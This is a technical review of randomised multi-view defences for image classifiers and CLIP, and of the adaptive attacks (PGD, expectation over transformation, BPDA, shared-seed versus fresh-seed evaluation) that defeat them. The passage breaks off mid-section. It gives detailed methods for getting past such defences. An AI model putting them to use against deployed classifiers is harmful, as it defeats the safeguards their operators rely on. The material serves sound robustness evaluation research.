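# Random multi-view augmentation defences under adaptive attacks, with and without a fixed random seed

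## Random views, adaptive attacks and the meaning of a fixed seed

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Neural networks are very vulnerable to such changes. Some defences leave the network unchanged and instead make several random copies of each incoming image (cropped, rotated, blurred or with added noise), classify every copy and combine the results, often giving more weight to copies that agree with one another. Each copy is called a view, and these are called multi-view defences. Authors often report that they have high accuracy under attack. How much that accuracy means depends on what the attacker knew about the defence, especially whether the attacker knew which random copies it would make.

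### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

The attacker may change an image only within a perturbation budget, ε. Usually, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε for a perturbation δ). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight steps. Changes this small should not alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They keep them as a well-defined test, arguing that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too.

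Finding a good δ is an optimisation problem. The attacker tries to maximise a loss L(f(x + δ), y), a number that grows as the output of the classifier f moves away from the true label y. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as a near-universal attack. It repeats one update:

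xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) ]

For each pixel, the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and the gradient's magnitude is discarded. α sets the size of the step, and the projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their networks were deterministic, so the conjecture does not automatically extend to a defence that redraws its views at every call, because PGD then faces a different function at every step.

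Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, compare defences for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it against short text descriptions of the candidate classes. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255 reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet breeds, and from 65.5% to 1.1% on flowers. Unlike clean accuracy, robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better attack can only lower it, so any published figure is an upper bound.

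A defence-oblivious attack targets the bare network, and the evaluator then shows the resulting images to the defended one. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) test their defence this way in *R-TPT*, computing the adversarial images on undefended CLIP. They call this the more realistic choice because attackers rely on open-source models and don't know which algorithm the victim runs. Such attackers surely exist, but the paper's code is public, which makes it hard to rely on attackers not knowing about the defence. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, by which a designer should assume that the enemy knows the system and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. On that view, withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and doesn't show whether the defence would withstand one who knows about it.

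*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence, using all knowledge of it and limited only by the stated threat model. An adaptive attacker facing a multi-view defence therefore attacks the whole pipeline, including the views and the weighting.

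### How a multi-view defence works

Defences use transformed views because transformations disrupt an adversarial perturbation more easily than the content of a picture. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, reports that flips, rotations and colour changes barely move CLIP's internal representation of a normal image but often spoil an attack. A defender can therefore transform the image and classify the result. However, the perturbations in question came from attackers who had not planned for the transformation.

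The first step is to draw the views. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) keep the original image as one view and make each of the others with an independent random draw from a family of shifts and rotations, colour jitter, blur and noise. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) also keep the original, but require every random view to include some smoothing or frequency filter because they expect the perturbation to be in the fine-grained detail. One shared network then encodes each view as a list of numbers (its features, or embedding) and produces a set of class scores for it, either directly or through a comparison with text.

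Unlike plain averaging, these defences then check how well the views agree, because their designers expect an attacked original to look out of place among its own transformed copies. Sheng and colleagues score each view by its average similarity to its nearest neighbours among the other views, and use the score to set the view's weight. Koziak and Guo correlate each view's features with those of all the others and discard the view that scores worst. Kim and Um transform each view once more and measure how far its embedding moves. They treat a large movement as a sign of corruption and use the measurement to set the strength of a corrective perturbation that they add to the view. All of these methods can be called consistency selection.

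Last, the defence aggregates the predictions by choosing the class c with the largest value of Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(c), where pᵢ(c) is the predicted probability of class c for view i and wᵢ is that view's weight. Kim and Um use equal weights at this stage, having already used their scores to correct the views.

The procedure does not check whether the label is correct. If most views agree on a wrong class, the weighting favours them and treats a view that still gives the correct class as the outlier. Agreement between views is useful evidence unless the attacker has caused it, which is a natural goal for an adaptive attack.

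The defended classifier can be written as g(x; ξ), where x is the image and ξ stands for the random draws, such as the crop, the angle and the noise. The output is a set of class scores, and the highest one gives the label. For any particular ξ, g is an ordinary deterministic function, no harder to attack in principle than another network of the same size. ξ must include every random draw, because an evaluator who fixes only the crops still has a random system. In Kim and Um's defence, it includes the second round of transformations, which supplies the agreement scores, and the random starting point of the correction.

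### Three evaluation regimes

Let ξ_attack be the random draws the attacker uses and ξ_test the draws the evaluator uses to score the result. This notation comes from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), which studies defences that clean up images with a generative model, but it applies to any randomised defence.

In a shared-seed attack, ξ_attack = ξ_test, so the attacker sees exactly the views used at test time and can run ordinary PGD against them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) calls this the deterministic white-box setting.

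In single-seed transfer, the attacker computes the perturbation on one set of random draws and the evaluator tests it on an independent set.

In a fresh-seed attack, the defence draws new values of ξ at every step of the attack and again at test time. The attacker knows the distribution of ξ but not the values that will be drawn at test time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define full knowledge of a random defence this way. Carlini and colleagues accept that these values may be kept secret, because the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract values that have not been drawn yet.

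For a perfect attacker the regimes have a fixed order. Let A(δ, ξ) equal 1 if g(x + δ; ξ) still gives the right label and 0 if not. Then the robust accuracy on this image is

shared seed: E_ξ [ min_δ A(δ, ξ) ]

fresh seed: min_δ E_ξ [ A(δ, ξ) ]

where E_ξ is the average over draws and min_δ picks the most damaging permitted perturbation. The only difference is who moves first. Someone who picks δ after seeing ξ can never do worse than someone who must pick it before, so the shared-seed figure is the lower of the two, or equal. A perturbation tuned to the wrong draw cannot beat the best all-round perturbation, so single-seed transfer gives the highest figure. Real attacks are imperfect, and measured numbers can break this order. When they do, the attack is the first suspect.

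### Attacking the average, and getting a gradient at all

The usual method for the fresh-seed regime came from a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, and produced a 3D-printed turtle that a standard network took for a rifle from most viewpoints. Their technique, expectation over transformation or EOT, puts the random transformations inside the optimisation. Against a defence g, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does best on average:

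maximise E_ξ [ L(g(x + δ; ξ), y) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute that average exactly when ξ ranges over endless crops and noise patterns. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample will do. At each PGD step the attacker draws K new values of ξ and uses

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(g(x + δ; ξₖ), y)

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, so more draws reduce the noise, but K draws take K times the compute. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of draws per step from one to ten against the diffusion-based defence DiffPure, its measured robust accuracy fell from 69% to 56%, even though the defence itself had not changed.

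A variant of EOT averages the class scores first and takes the loss of the average, instead of averaging the losses. The two forms have different gradients under the usual cross-entropy loss, so a careful report should specify which one the attacker used. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, prefer to average the scores because they treat the average itself as the classifier they want to defend. The average F(x) = E_ξ [ g(x; ξ) ] is a deterministic function even though each draw is random, and a defender can approximate it as closely as desired by averaging more draws. They also warn that an evaluator who stops at the first error will count chance errors as successful attacks. With about 10 draws per prediction, many of their images flipped between right and wrong labels by chance, while with about 150 they were consistently right.

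EOT needs useful gradients, which some steps of a defence don't provide. JPEG compression rounds its numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Choosing which view to drop causes a similar problem, because a small change to the image either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it abruptly to another view. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner handle such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, so that the loss is correct, but replaces the problematic step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step h returns roughly its input, h(x) ≈ x, the simplest approximation is the identity. The attacker then takes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the original as if h were not there. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations.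 In their experiments, using the approximation on both passes was many times less effective or didn't work at all.

The identity is a poor approximation of crops and rotations, which move the pixels. The attacker does not need it there, however, because shifts, rotations and rescalings amount to a matrix multiplication, which Athalye and colleagues could differentiate directly. A realistic attack on a multi-view defence therefore combines true gradients through the views, BPDA through a hard selection rule, and EOT applied to the whole defence.

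If the attacker skips this work, the defence may look strong because of gradient masking, in which the attack lacks useful gradients but the adversarial images still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that results from a defence's design, whether through steps with missing or false gradients, randomness, or very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found the problem in seven. Their adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Signs of masking include a single-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without gradients beating one that has them, random guessing finding adversarial images that PGD missed, and attack success staying below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit. Randomness makes masking harder to diagnose,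 and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which describes a later set of successful attacks, concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

### Whose seed?

Computers generate random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. The phrase "we fixed the seed" is common in this literature and can describe quite different situations.

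A defender can reuse one seed in deployment. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) builds such defences by resetting the seed before each prediction, so that every image receives the same set of random corruptions. The deployed system is then g(x; ξ₀) for a single ξ₀, and it always gives the same answer for a given image. The attacker may or may not know ξ₀. Carlini and colleagues are wary of using fixed random values as secrets, because someone who can query the system may be able to work them out. Lucas and colleagues leave open how much an attacker gains from knowing the seed.

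In the shared-seed regime, the evaluator gives the attacker the random draws used at test time, regardless of how the deployed system handles randomness. Liu and colleagues note that this may describe a real threat if the attacker has learned the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. More often it serves as a diagnostic, and Carlini and colleagues recommend switching the randomness off first to confirm that the attack works.

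Setting a seed at the top of a script lets others reproduce the numbers, but it does not establish what the attacker knows. The generator advances after every draw, so the attack and the test normally use different views, and rerunning the script repeats the same sequence of different views. If the script instead resets the seed before each call to the defence, the experiment becomes a shared-seed attack. If it prepares one set of views for the attack and another for the test, the result is single-seed transfer. A reader told only that the seed was 0 cannot tell which of these experiments was run.

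### A toy example

In a simple example, a defence has three transforms, T₁, T₂ and T₃. For each image, it picks one uniformly at random, applies it and classifies the result. There are two classes, and the classifier is always right without an attack. The attacker can find four useful perturbations within the budget. The first three, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, fool the classifier only under T₁, T₂ and T₃ respectively, and the fourth, δ₁₂, fools it under both T₁ and T₂. No permitted perturbation works under all three transforms.

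With a shared seed the attacker sees which transform is coming and plays the perturbation that matches. Robust accuracy is 0%.

In single-seed transfer, the attacker optimises against one draw, say T₁, and finds δ₁. δ₁₂ would work equally well against T₁, so the attacker has no reason to prefer it. When the defence redraws, T₁ comes up one time in three, so robust accuracy is 67%. With fresh seeds and EOT, the attacker compares average success across draws. δ₁ fools a third of them and δ₁₂ fools two thirds, so the attacker chooses δ₁₂ and robust accuracy is 33%. That figure assumes a single attempt. If the attacker can submit the same image five times, the chance that the defence classifies it correctly every time is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%.

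If the defence draws five random views and takes a majority vote, the vote under δ₁₂ is correct only if T₃ is drawn at least three times, which has a probability of 51/243, about 21%. Under δ₁, the vote is correct if T₁ is drawn at most twice, which has a probability of about 79%. An attacker with the shared seed still succeeds every time by using δ₃ when T₃ is drawn at least three times and δ₁₂ otherwise, since T₁ and T₂ then make up at least three of the five views.

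| Attack | Perturbation | One random view | Vote over five views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared seed | whichever suits the draw | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh seeds, EOT | δ₁₂ | 33% | 21% |
| Tuned to T₁ alone | δ₁ | 67% | 79% |

Voting has made the defence look better against the weak attack but made it worse against the strong one. Adding views increases both effects, and with 25 views the weak attack succeeds about 4% of the time and the strong one about 96%. A large vote removes chance and returns the class that most transforms would give, so it is a small-scale version of Hill and colleagues' deterministic average. A defender who tests only with perturbations like δ₁ will therefore see accuracy rise with every added view and conclude that adding views makes the defence robust.

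The example also shows how a fixed seed changes the reported score. Using the same fixed seed for the attack and the test gives the single-view defence a score of 0%, which understates its robustness if real attackers cannot see the draws. Fixing the seed only for the attack gives it 67%, twice what it would score against a competent attacker. If the defender fixes the seed in deployment and it leaks, an attacker who knows it can succeed on the first attempt. An attacker who does not know the seed can send δ₁₂ and then, if that fails, δ₃, and is certain to succeed by the second attempt.

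Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap in accuracy between shared and fresh seeds. Liu and Wei treat the accuracy that survives a shared seed as the defence's true robustness and attribute the remainder to gradient masking. That is too severe for the toy example, where the 33% holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the distribution, because no single perturbation works against all three transforms. Only the rise from 33% to 67% comes from a weak attack. In a real defence, the remainder could come from the randomness itself, a weak attack or both, and a shared-seed test alone cannot separate them.

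The outcome depends on whether a perturbation that defeats nearly every view exists within the budget. Early evidence on EOT is discouraging for defenders. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 new random combinations of rescaling, rotation, brightness changes, noise and shifts. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. However, they limited visible difference without setting a fixed cap per pixel, and they found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Drastic enough views and a small enough attack budget could therefore still produce the same result as the toy example, though such views would also reduce clean accuracy.

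## The Barrage of Random Transforms and other early random pre-processing

The first random pre-processing defences relied on attackers having to anticipate many views. Over about five years, attackers broke one defence after another, designers added more randomness in response, and attackers then had to learn to handle noisier gradients.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two random steps before ordinary classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, and the second places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 canvas. Together they allow 12,528 patterns. The networks needed no retraining. On 5,000 images that all the networks had classified correctly, they still got between 97.3%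 and 99.3% right with the random steps added. Combined with an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images), the defence came second of 107 in a 2017 competition.

Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. One did not know about the random steps, one computed the attack through a single fixed pattern (single-seed transfer), and one attacked 21 fixed patterns at once. The table shows the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, against the C&W and FGSM attacks. C&W searches iteratively for a small perturbation, while FGSM takes a single gradient step, here with a budget of 10/255.

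| Attacker | C&W | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One fixed pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 62.9% | 32.8% |

Randomness explains little of the high C&W figures. C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images lie close to the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can restore the correct label. In one check the defence only enlarged the image from 330 to 331 pixels, with no random choice, and Inception-v3 still classified 97.8% of the C&W images correctly. The attacker had computed those images without accounting for the resizing, and an attack that included it would have faced an ordinary deterministic network.

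Xie and colleagues accepted that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge. EOT needs only a fresh sample of patterns at each step. In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues found that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to those patterns. With EOT and a budget of about 8/255, they reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and made the model output their chosen label for every image. These figures held even when an attack counted as successful only if the defence failed on all ten of ten draws. In terms of the earlier toy example, a perturbation that works under nearly every transform did exist within the budget.

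Attacks in the same study broke a set of input transformations, some of them random. The designers of those transformations had called the attacker's ignorance of the random draws "particularly crucial". *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also reports adaptive attacks that defeated all three randomised defences it examined, including its own. The obvious response was to use far more randomness.

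### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak defences into one, known as BaRT. Its pool held 25 transforms, including noise, blur, colour changes, JPEG compression, cropping and swirling. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, Raff's team could defeat each transform alone every time, and earlier work had broken combinations of up to three. The team hoped that no single perturbation would survive a combination of ten.

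For each image, BaRT picks k transforms at random, applies them in random order and draws a random strength for each, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95. The designers set these ranges by eye on ten training images, keeping them mild enough that a person could still recognise the picture, and then fine-tuned the network on transformed images. In a later formal version of the scheme, a view is

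t(x; θ) = t_S ∘ … ∘ t₂ ∘ t₁(x)

where θ contains three draws for each of the S positions: the type of transform (without replacement), whether to apply it, and how strongly. Choosing ten transforms from a pool of about 25 allows more than ten trillion ordered sequences, even before the strengths vary.

On ImageNet, BaRT reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76% to 65%. NVIDIA reports accuracy under attack of 16% with five transforms and 36% with ten. The advertised 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with the 1.5% accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label never succeeded against ten transforms.

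Unlike the tests of random resizing, the BaRT paper made a serious attempt at an adaptive, fresh-seed attack. It used PGD with up to 40 EOT draws, trained networks to approximate the transforms for BPDA, and used almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA server. The absolute cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.37 with one transform and 0.016 with ten, so with ten transforms successive gradients were nearly orthogonal. The paper took this as evidence that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations of transforms, but gradient estimates made up mostly of error would also be nearly orthogonal.

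### Why the first evaluation of BaRT misled

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The original attack on BaRT took gradients through small neural networks, each trained to reproduce one transform's output. Most of the transforms have usable gradients of their own, so Sitawarin and colleagues compared several ways of getting a gradient. They kept the rest of the attack the same, with 40 PGD steps, EOT and a budget of 16/255.

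| Gradient used by the attacker | Nearly full BaRT | Differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Surrogate networks for most transforms | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transform | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, surrogates elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact throughout | not applicable | 26.1% |

The attack worked better when it treated the transforms as doing nothing than when it used the trained surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a surrogate could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image moves content much further. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The surrogates were trained only on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transforms had already altered. Since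 the attacker multiplies gradients through the whole chain of transforms, one bad surrogate can spoil the overall gradient.

The problem was hard to see from the training error. Every surrogate had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but that still allows a typical error of about 25 colour steps out of 255, more than the attacker's budget of 16. BPDA also needs a surrogate with a useful slope, which a close match in output does not guarantee.

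The 25.2% is only an upper bound, because it comes from 40 steps of ordinary EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues then dropped the non-differentiable transforms and built the strongest defence they could, using an automated search to tune the strengths and probabilities of up to 33 transforms. This defence still had 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under ordinary EOT with the correct gradients, so bad surrogates could not be the whole explanation.

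The remaining problem was variance. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of stochastic gradient descent after T steps is of order 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Halving the noise is then worth as much, in the second term, as running four times as many steps. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, but the formula suggested where to look, and the new attack made four changes:

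- It averages the raw class scores over the draws and then maximises max_{j≠y} F_j − F_y, the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, where F is the average score. Ordinary EOT averages the losses instead, which gives noisier gradients.
- All the draws within one step use the same order of transforms. This biases the gradient but makes it less noisy, and on its own it reduced accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.
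- On the backward pass, it halves the gradient through the network's residual blocks, so that more of the signal comes through the skip connections around them. The trick comes from work on transferring attacks between networks. It suits this problem because each new draw of transforms acts like a network the attacker has not seen.
- It updates the image with AggMo, an optimiser that combines several momentum terms, each averaging past gradients over a different span.

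Together these changes reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 6.3%. The optimiser contributed most. AggMo alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the skip-connection trick without momentum lowered it to 51%. Increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 left accuracy under the old method at around 75% after 200 steps, but reduced it from 70.7% to 62.5% with the new loss. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before it levelled off. Sitawarin and colleagues computed each adversarial image once and scored it on ten new seeds, so the 6.3% is a fresh-seed result.

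AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, left accuracy at 85.5%, even with expectation over transformation (EOT) added. It usually stops attacking an image the first time the model misclassifies it, and against a random defence that first mistake is often due to chance.

The outcome on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was less one-sided. At 8/255, the tuned defence's accuracy fell only from 33.8% under ordinary EOT to 29.9% under the new attack, whereas an undefended network scored zero, so the transforms did provide some protection. But the defence's clean accuracy was much lower, at 81% compared with 95% for the undefended network, and an adversarially trained network with about the same clean accuracy as the defence reached 45% to 47% under attack.

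### Defences that plain PGD can break

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether breaking a random defence required EOT. They took five defences that Athalye and colleagues and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had broken using EOT, and reran the published attack code with one random draw per step, adjusting only settings such as the number and size of the steps. Without EOT, the attacks succeeded on between 96.1% and 100% of images, compared with 100% for the original attacks.

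An attack using 200 gradient computations completely defeated random resizing and padding, whereas the EOT attack had used 30,000. Its 200 steps could sample at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, under 2% of the number that was supposed to make the attack impossible. Attacks using 50 gradient computations and a budget of 8/255 also succeeded on every image against a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, both with 50 plain steps and with ten steps of five draws each.

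Even without EOT, the seed was not fixed and the defence redrew its transform at every step, so a long run of small steps still averaged over many draws. Xie and colleagues' single-pattern attack also used one pattern at a time, but it was the same pattern at every step, so the perturbation fitted only that pattern.

Explicitly averaging gradients over several random draws per step begins to help the attack when the noise is larger. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds heavy Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) to its input, trying to make it predict a chosen wrong label. With 1,000 gradient computations, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw. Sitawarin and colleagues' results for BaRT-like defences, against which even ordinary EOT was inadequate, also belong at this noisier end.

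### Robustness against invariance

More randomness makes gradients noisier, but it also makes images harder to classify. Designers usually compensate by training the network on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection.

A classifier F is invariant to the transforms if F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw θ. The defended system then always gives the same label as the undefended network, so any perturbation that fools one fools the other. The argument for partial invariance uses a small example in which each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other. An attacker may shift the input by up to ε. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

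1. The best undefended classifier takes the sign of x. Its clean accuracy is Φ(1), and it remains right on a fraction Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1) of the inputs it got right before the attack.
2. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ². The classifier still has its boundary at zero, so the shift pushes one class onto the boundary and the other away from it. Clean accuracy falls, but the fraction that survives the attack rises.
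3. Training on the shifted inputs moves the boundary to 1. Clean accuracy recovers in part, and the surviving fraction falls.
4. A majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise. The system then behaves exactly like the undefended classifier, with the original clean accuracy and the original vulnerability.

Gao and colleagues prove that within this setting the protection strictly decreases as invariance increases. Their measure, however, counts only inputs that were right before the attack. Putting ε = 0.5 and σ = 1 into the formulas shows how much that matters:

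| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still right, of those right before | Right under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Boundary retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift never improved robust accuracy as usually defined, which is shown in the last column. It made the classifier wrong on many vulnerable inputs before any attack, so the inputs that remained were the easier ones. Gao and colleagues make a similar point, that the apparent robustness of these defences results from errors the defences introduce.

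Their experiments on real images follow the same pattern. They applied up to six BaRT transforms in front of an Imagenette classifier, took a majority vote over 500 predictions and attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen label were almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more successful after it. They did not test the full barrage of transforms because training required too much computation.

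In their plain-language companion piece, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that randomness hinders attackers who cannot see inside the model and can query it only a few times. They found no evidence that random pre-processing withstands attackers with full access.

### Averaging over fixed views

Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) averages predictions over several views of an image without randomising them at test time. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's class scores over the original image, its mirror image and a few slightly shifted crops. They chose the crop positions at random once, then fixed them. Exact gradients are available because the transforms only move pixels. The team ran AutoAttack against the whole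 averaged system, so the attacker knew every view used at test time.

Under this attack, TTE raised the accuracy of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by an average of 2.04 points at a budget of 8/255. One of them, trained with TRADES, went from 53.1% to 55.5%, and the mirror image alone accounted for 1.7 of those 2.4 points. Pérez and colleagues reported the best set of views for each network, which slightly inflates the averages. Their checks showed no signs of gradient masking. Accuracy stopped falling once the attack had enough steps, it dropped to 0.01% at a very large budget, and gradient-based attacks were more effective than the gradient-free one.

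An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gained more, from 16.2% to 29.8%, though at a budget of only 2/255. Such networks fall to roughly zero at the usual budget. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the same test showed a gain from 0.7% to 1.7%.

TTE helped only when the network had trained on the same transforms. When Pérez and colleagues trained a TRADES network without crops and then added four crops at test time, robust accuracy fell from 48.6% to 41.4%. Clean accuracy also fell, but that does not explain the whole drop, because the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell too, from 59% to 53%. Adding blurred views to a network that had not trained on blur also hurt. Unfamiliar views gave no protection once the attacker knew which views to expect. This does not contradict the trade-off, because Gao and colleagues describe protection that comes from unpredictable errors, and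 TTE has none. Its small gain comes from averaging views that the network already handles well.

### Models that already ignore the transforms

Many later multi-view defences, including those for CLIP, start from a model that is already fairly insensitive to crops, flips and colour changes. The trade-off applies to them less directly than this insensitivity suggests, because exact invariance must also hold for attacked images, and good accuracy on transformed clean images does not establish that. Resizing clean images barely affected Xie and colleagues' networks, but resizing attacked images undid almost every C&W attack computed on the undefended network, so the networks were far from invariant on those images.

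Gao and colleagues recommend, as a goal, that the model's answers vary under the transforms only when someone has tampered with the image. The protection lasts only if the answers still vary on images that an attacker has optimised across the transforms. With random resizing they did not, and accuracy fell to zero without any fine-tuning. A likely reason is that a network that responds similarly to the clean views relies on similar features in all of them, so the gradients from different views point in largely the same direction. The success of plain PGD with 200 steps fits that explanation but does not prove it.

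Sitawarin and colleagues' results on two datasets also fit the trade-off. On Imagenette, the tuned defence lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points and had 6% accuracy under attack; on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and had 30% accuracy under attack. Two datasets with different attack budgets are weak evidence for a general rule, and an insensitive model might keep more protection with harsher views than resizing. But such a model can be expected to do well against adversarial images computed on the network without its random transforms, whether or not its defence would survive an adaptive attack.

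## Prompt tuning and feature steering over 64 random views

CLIP, the model that most recent multi-view defences protect, consists of an image encoder F and a text encoder G, trained together on a very large collection of captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar features. To classify a picture, a user puts the name of each candidate class c into a template such as "a photo of a [class]" and encodes it as g_c. The picture's feature is f = F(x), and the probability of class c is

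p_c(x) = exp(cos(f, g_c) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, gⱼ) / τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant, usually 0.01. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. With τ this small, raising one class's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its odds against any other class by about 2.7, so an attacker need not move the feature far.

Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most use one of a few public versions, which attackers can also download. Several research groups have therefore built defences that work at test time and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. Three of them, R-TPT, TTP and T-VSS, use 64 views of an image. In *T-VSS*, Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested all three against an attacker who knows about the views and the adaptation, so their results are the most direct evidence on this report's question.

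### How the defences draw their views

R-TPT and T-VSS use the same procedure, which keeps the image as received and adds 63 random views. To make each view, they crop a random part of the image, resize it, randomly flip it or leave it as is, and then apply AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture. AugMix runs three chains of one to three operations each. The nine possible operations are automatic contrast, histogram equalisation, posterising (reducing the number of colour levels), solarising (inverting bright pixels), rotation, and shears and shifts along either axis, all at a mild setting. AugMix then averages the three results with random weights and mixes that average with the unaltered crop in random proportions.

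In g(x; ξ), ξ therefore holds 63 independent sets of crop positions, flips, operations and mixing weights. TTP also uses AugMix views, but only for images that fail a preliminary check.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* that such views disrupt an ordinary attack because cropping or flipping moves the pixels, so a perturbation fitted to their original positions no longer lines up. Some views are still affected by the attack, while others give confident and sensible predictions.

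### R-TPT

R-TPT builds on test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which replaces the words "a photo of a" with adjustable numbers. TPT selects a set B of views on which CLIP is confident, averages their predictions into p̄, and changes the prompt to make that average more confident. It measures confidence by the entropy H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Sheng and colleagues split this objective into two parts:

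H(p̄) = (1/|B|) Σ_b [ H(p_b) + KL(p_b ‖ p̄) ]

The KL divergence measures how far view b's prediction lies from the average, so minimising it pushes the views to agree. This is harmful if the attacked original has pulled the average towards a wrong class. R-TPT drops the KL term and minimises only the entropy of each view separately.

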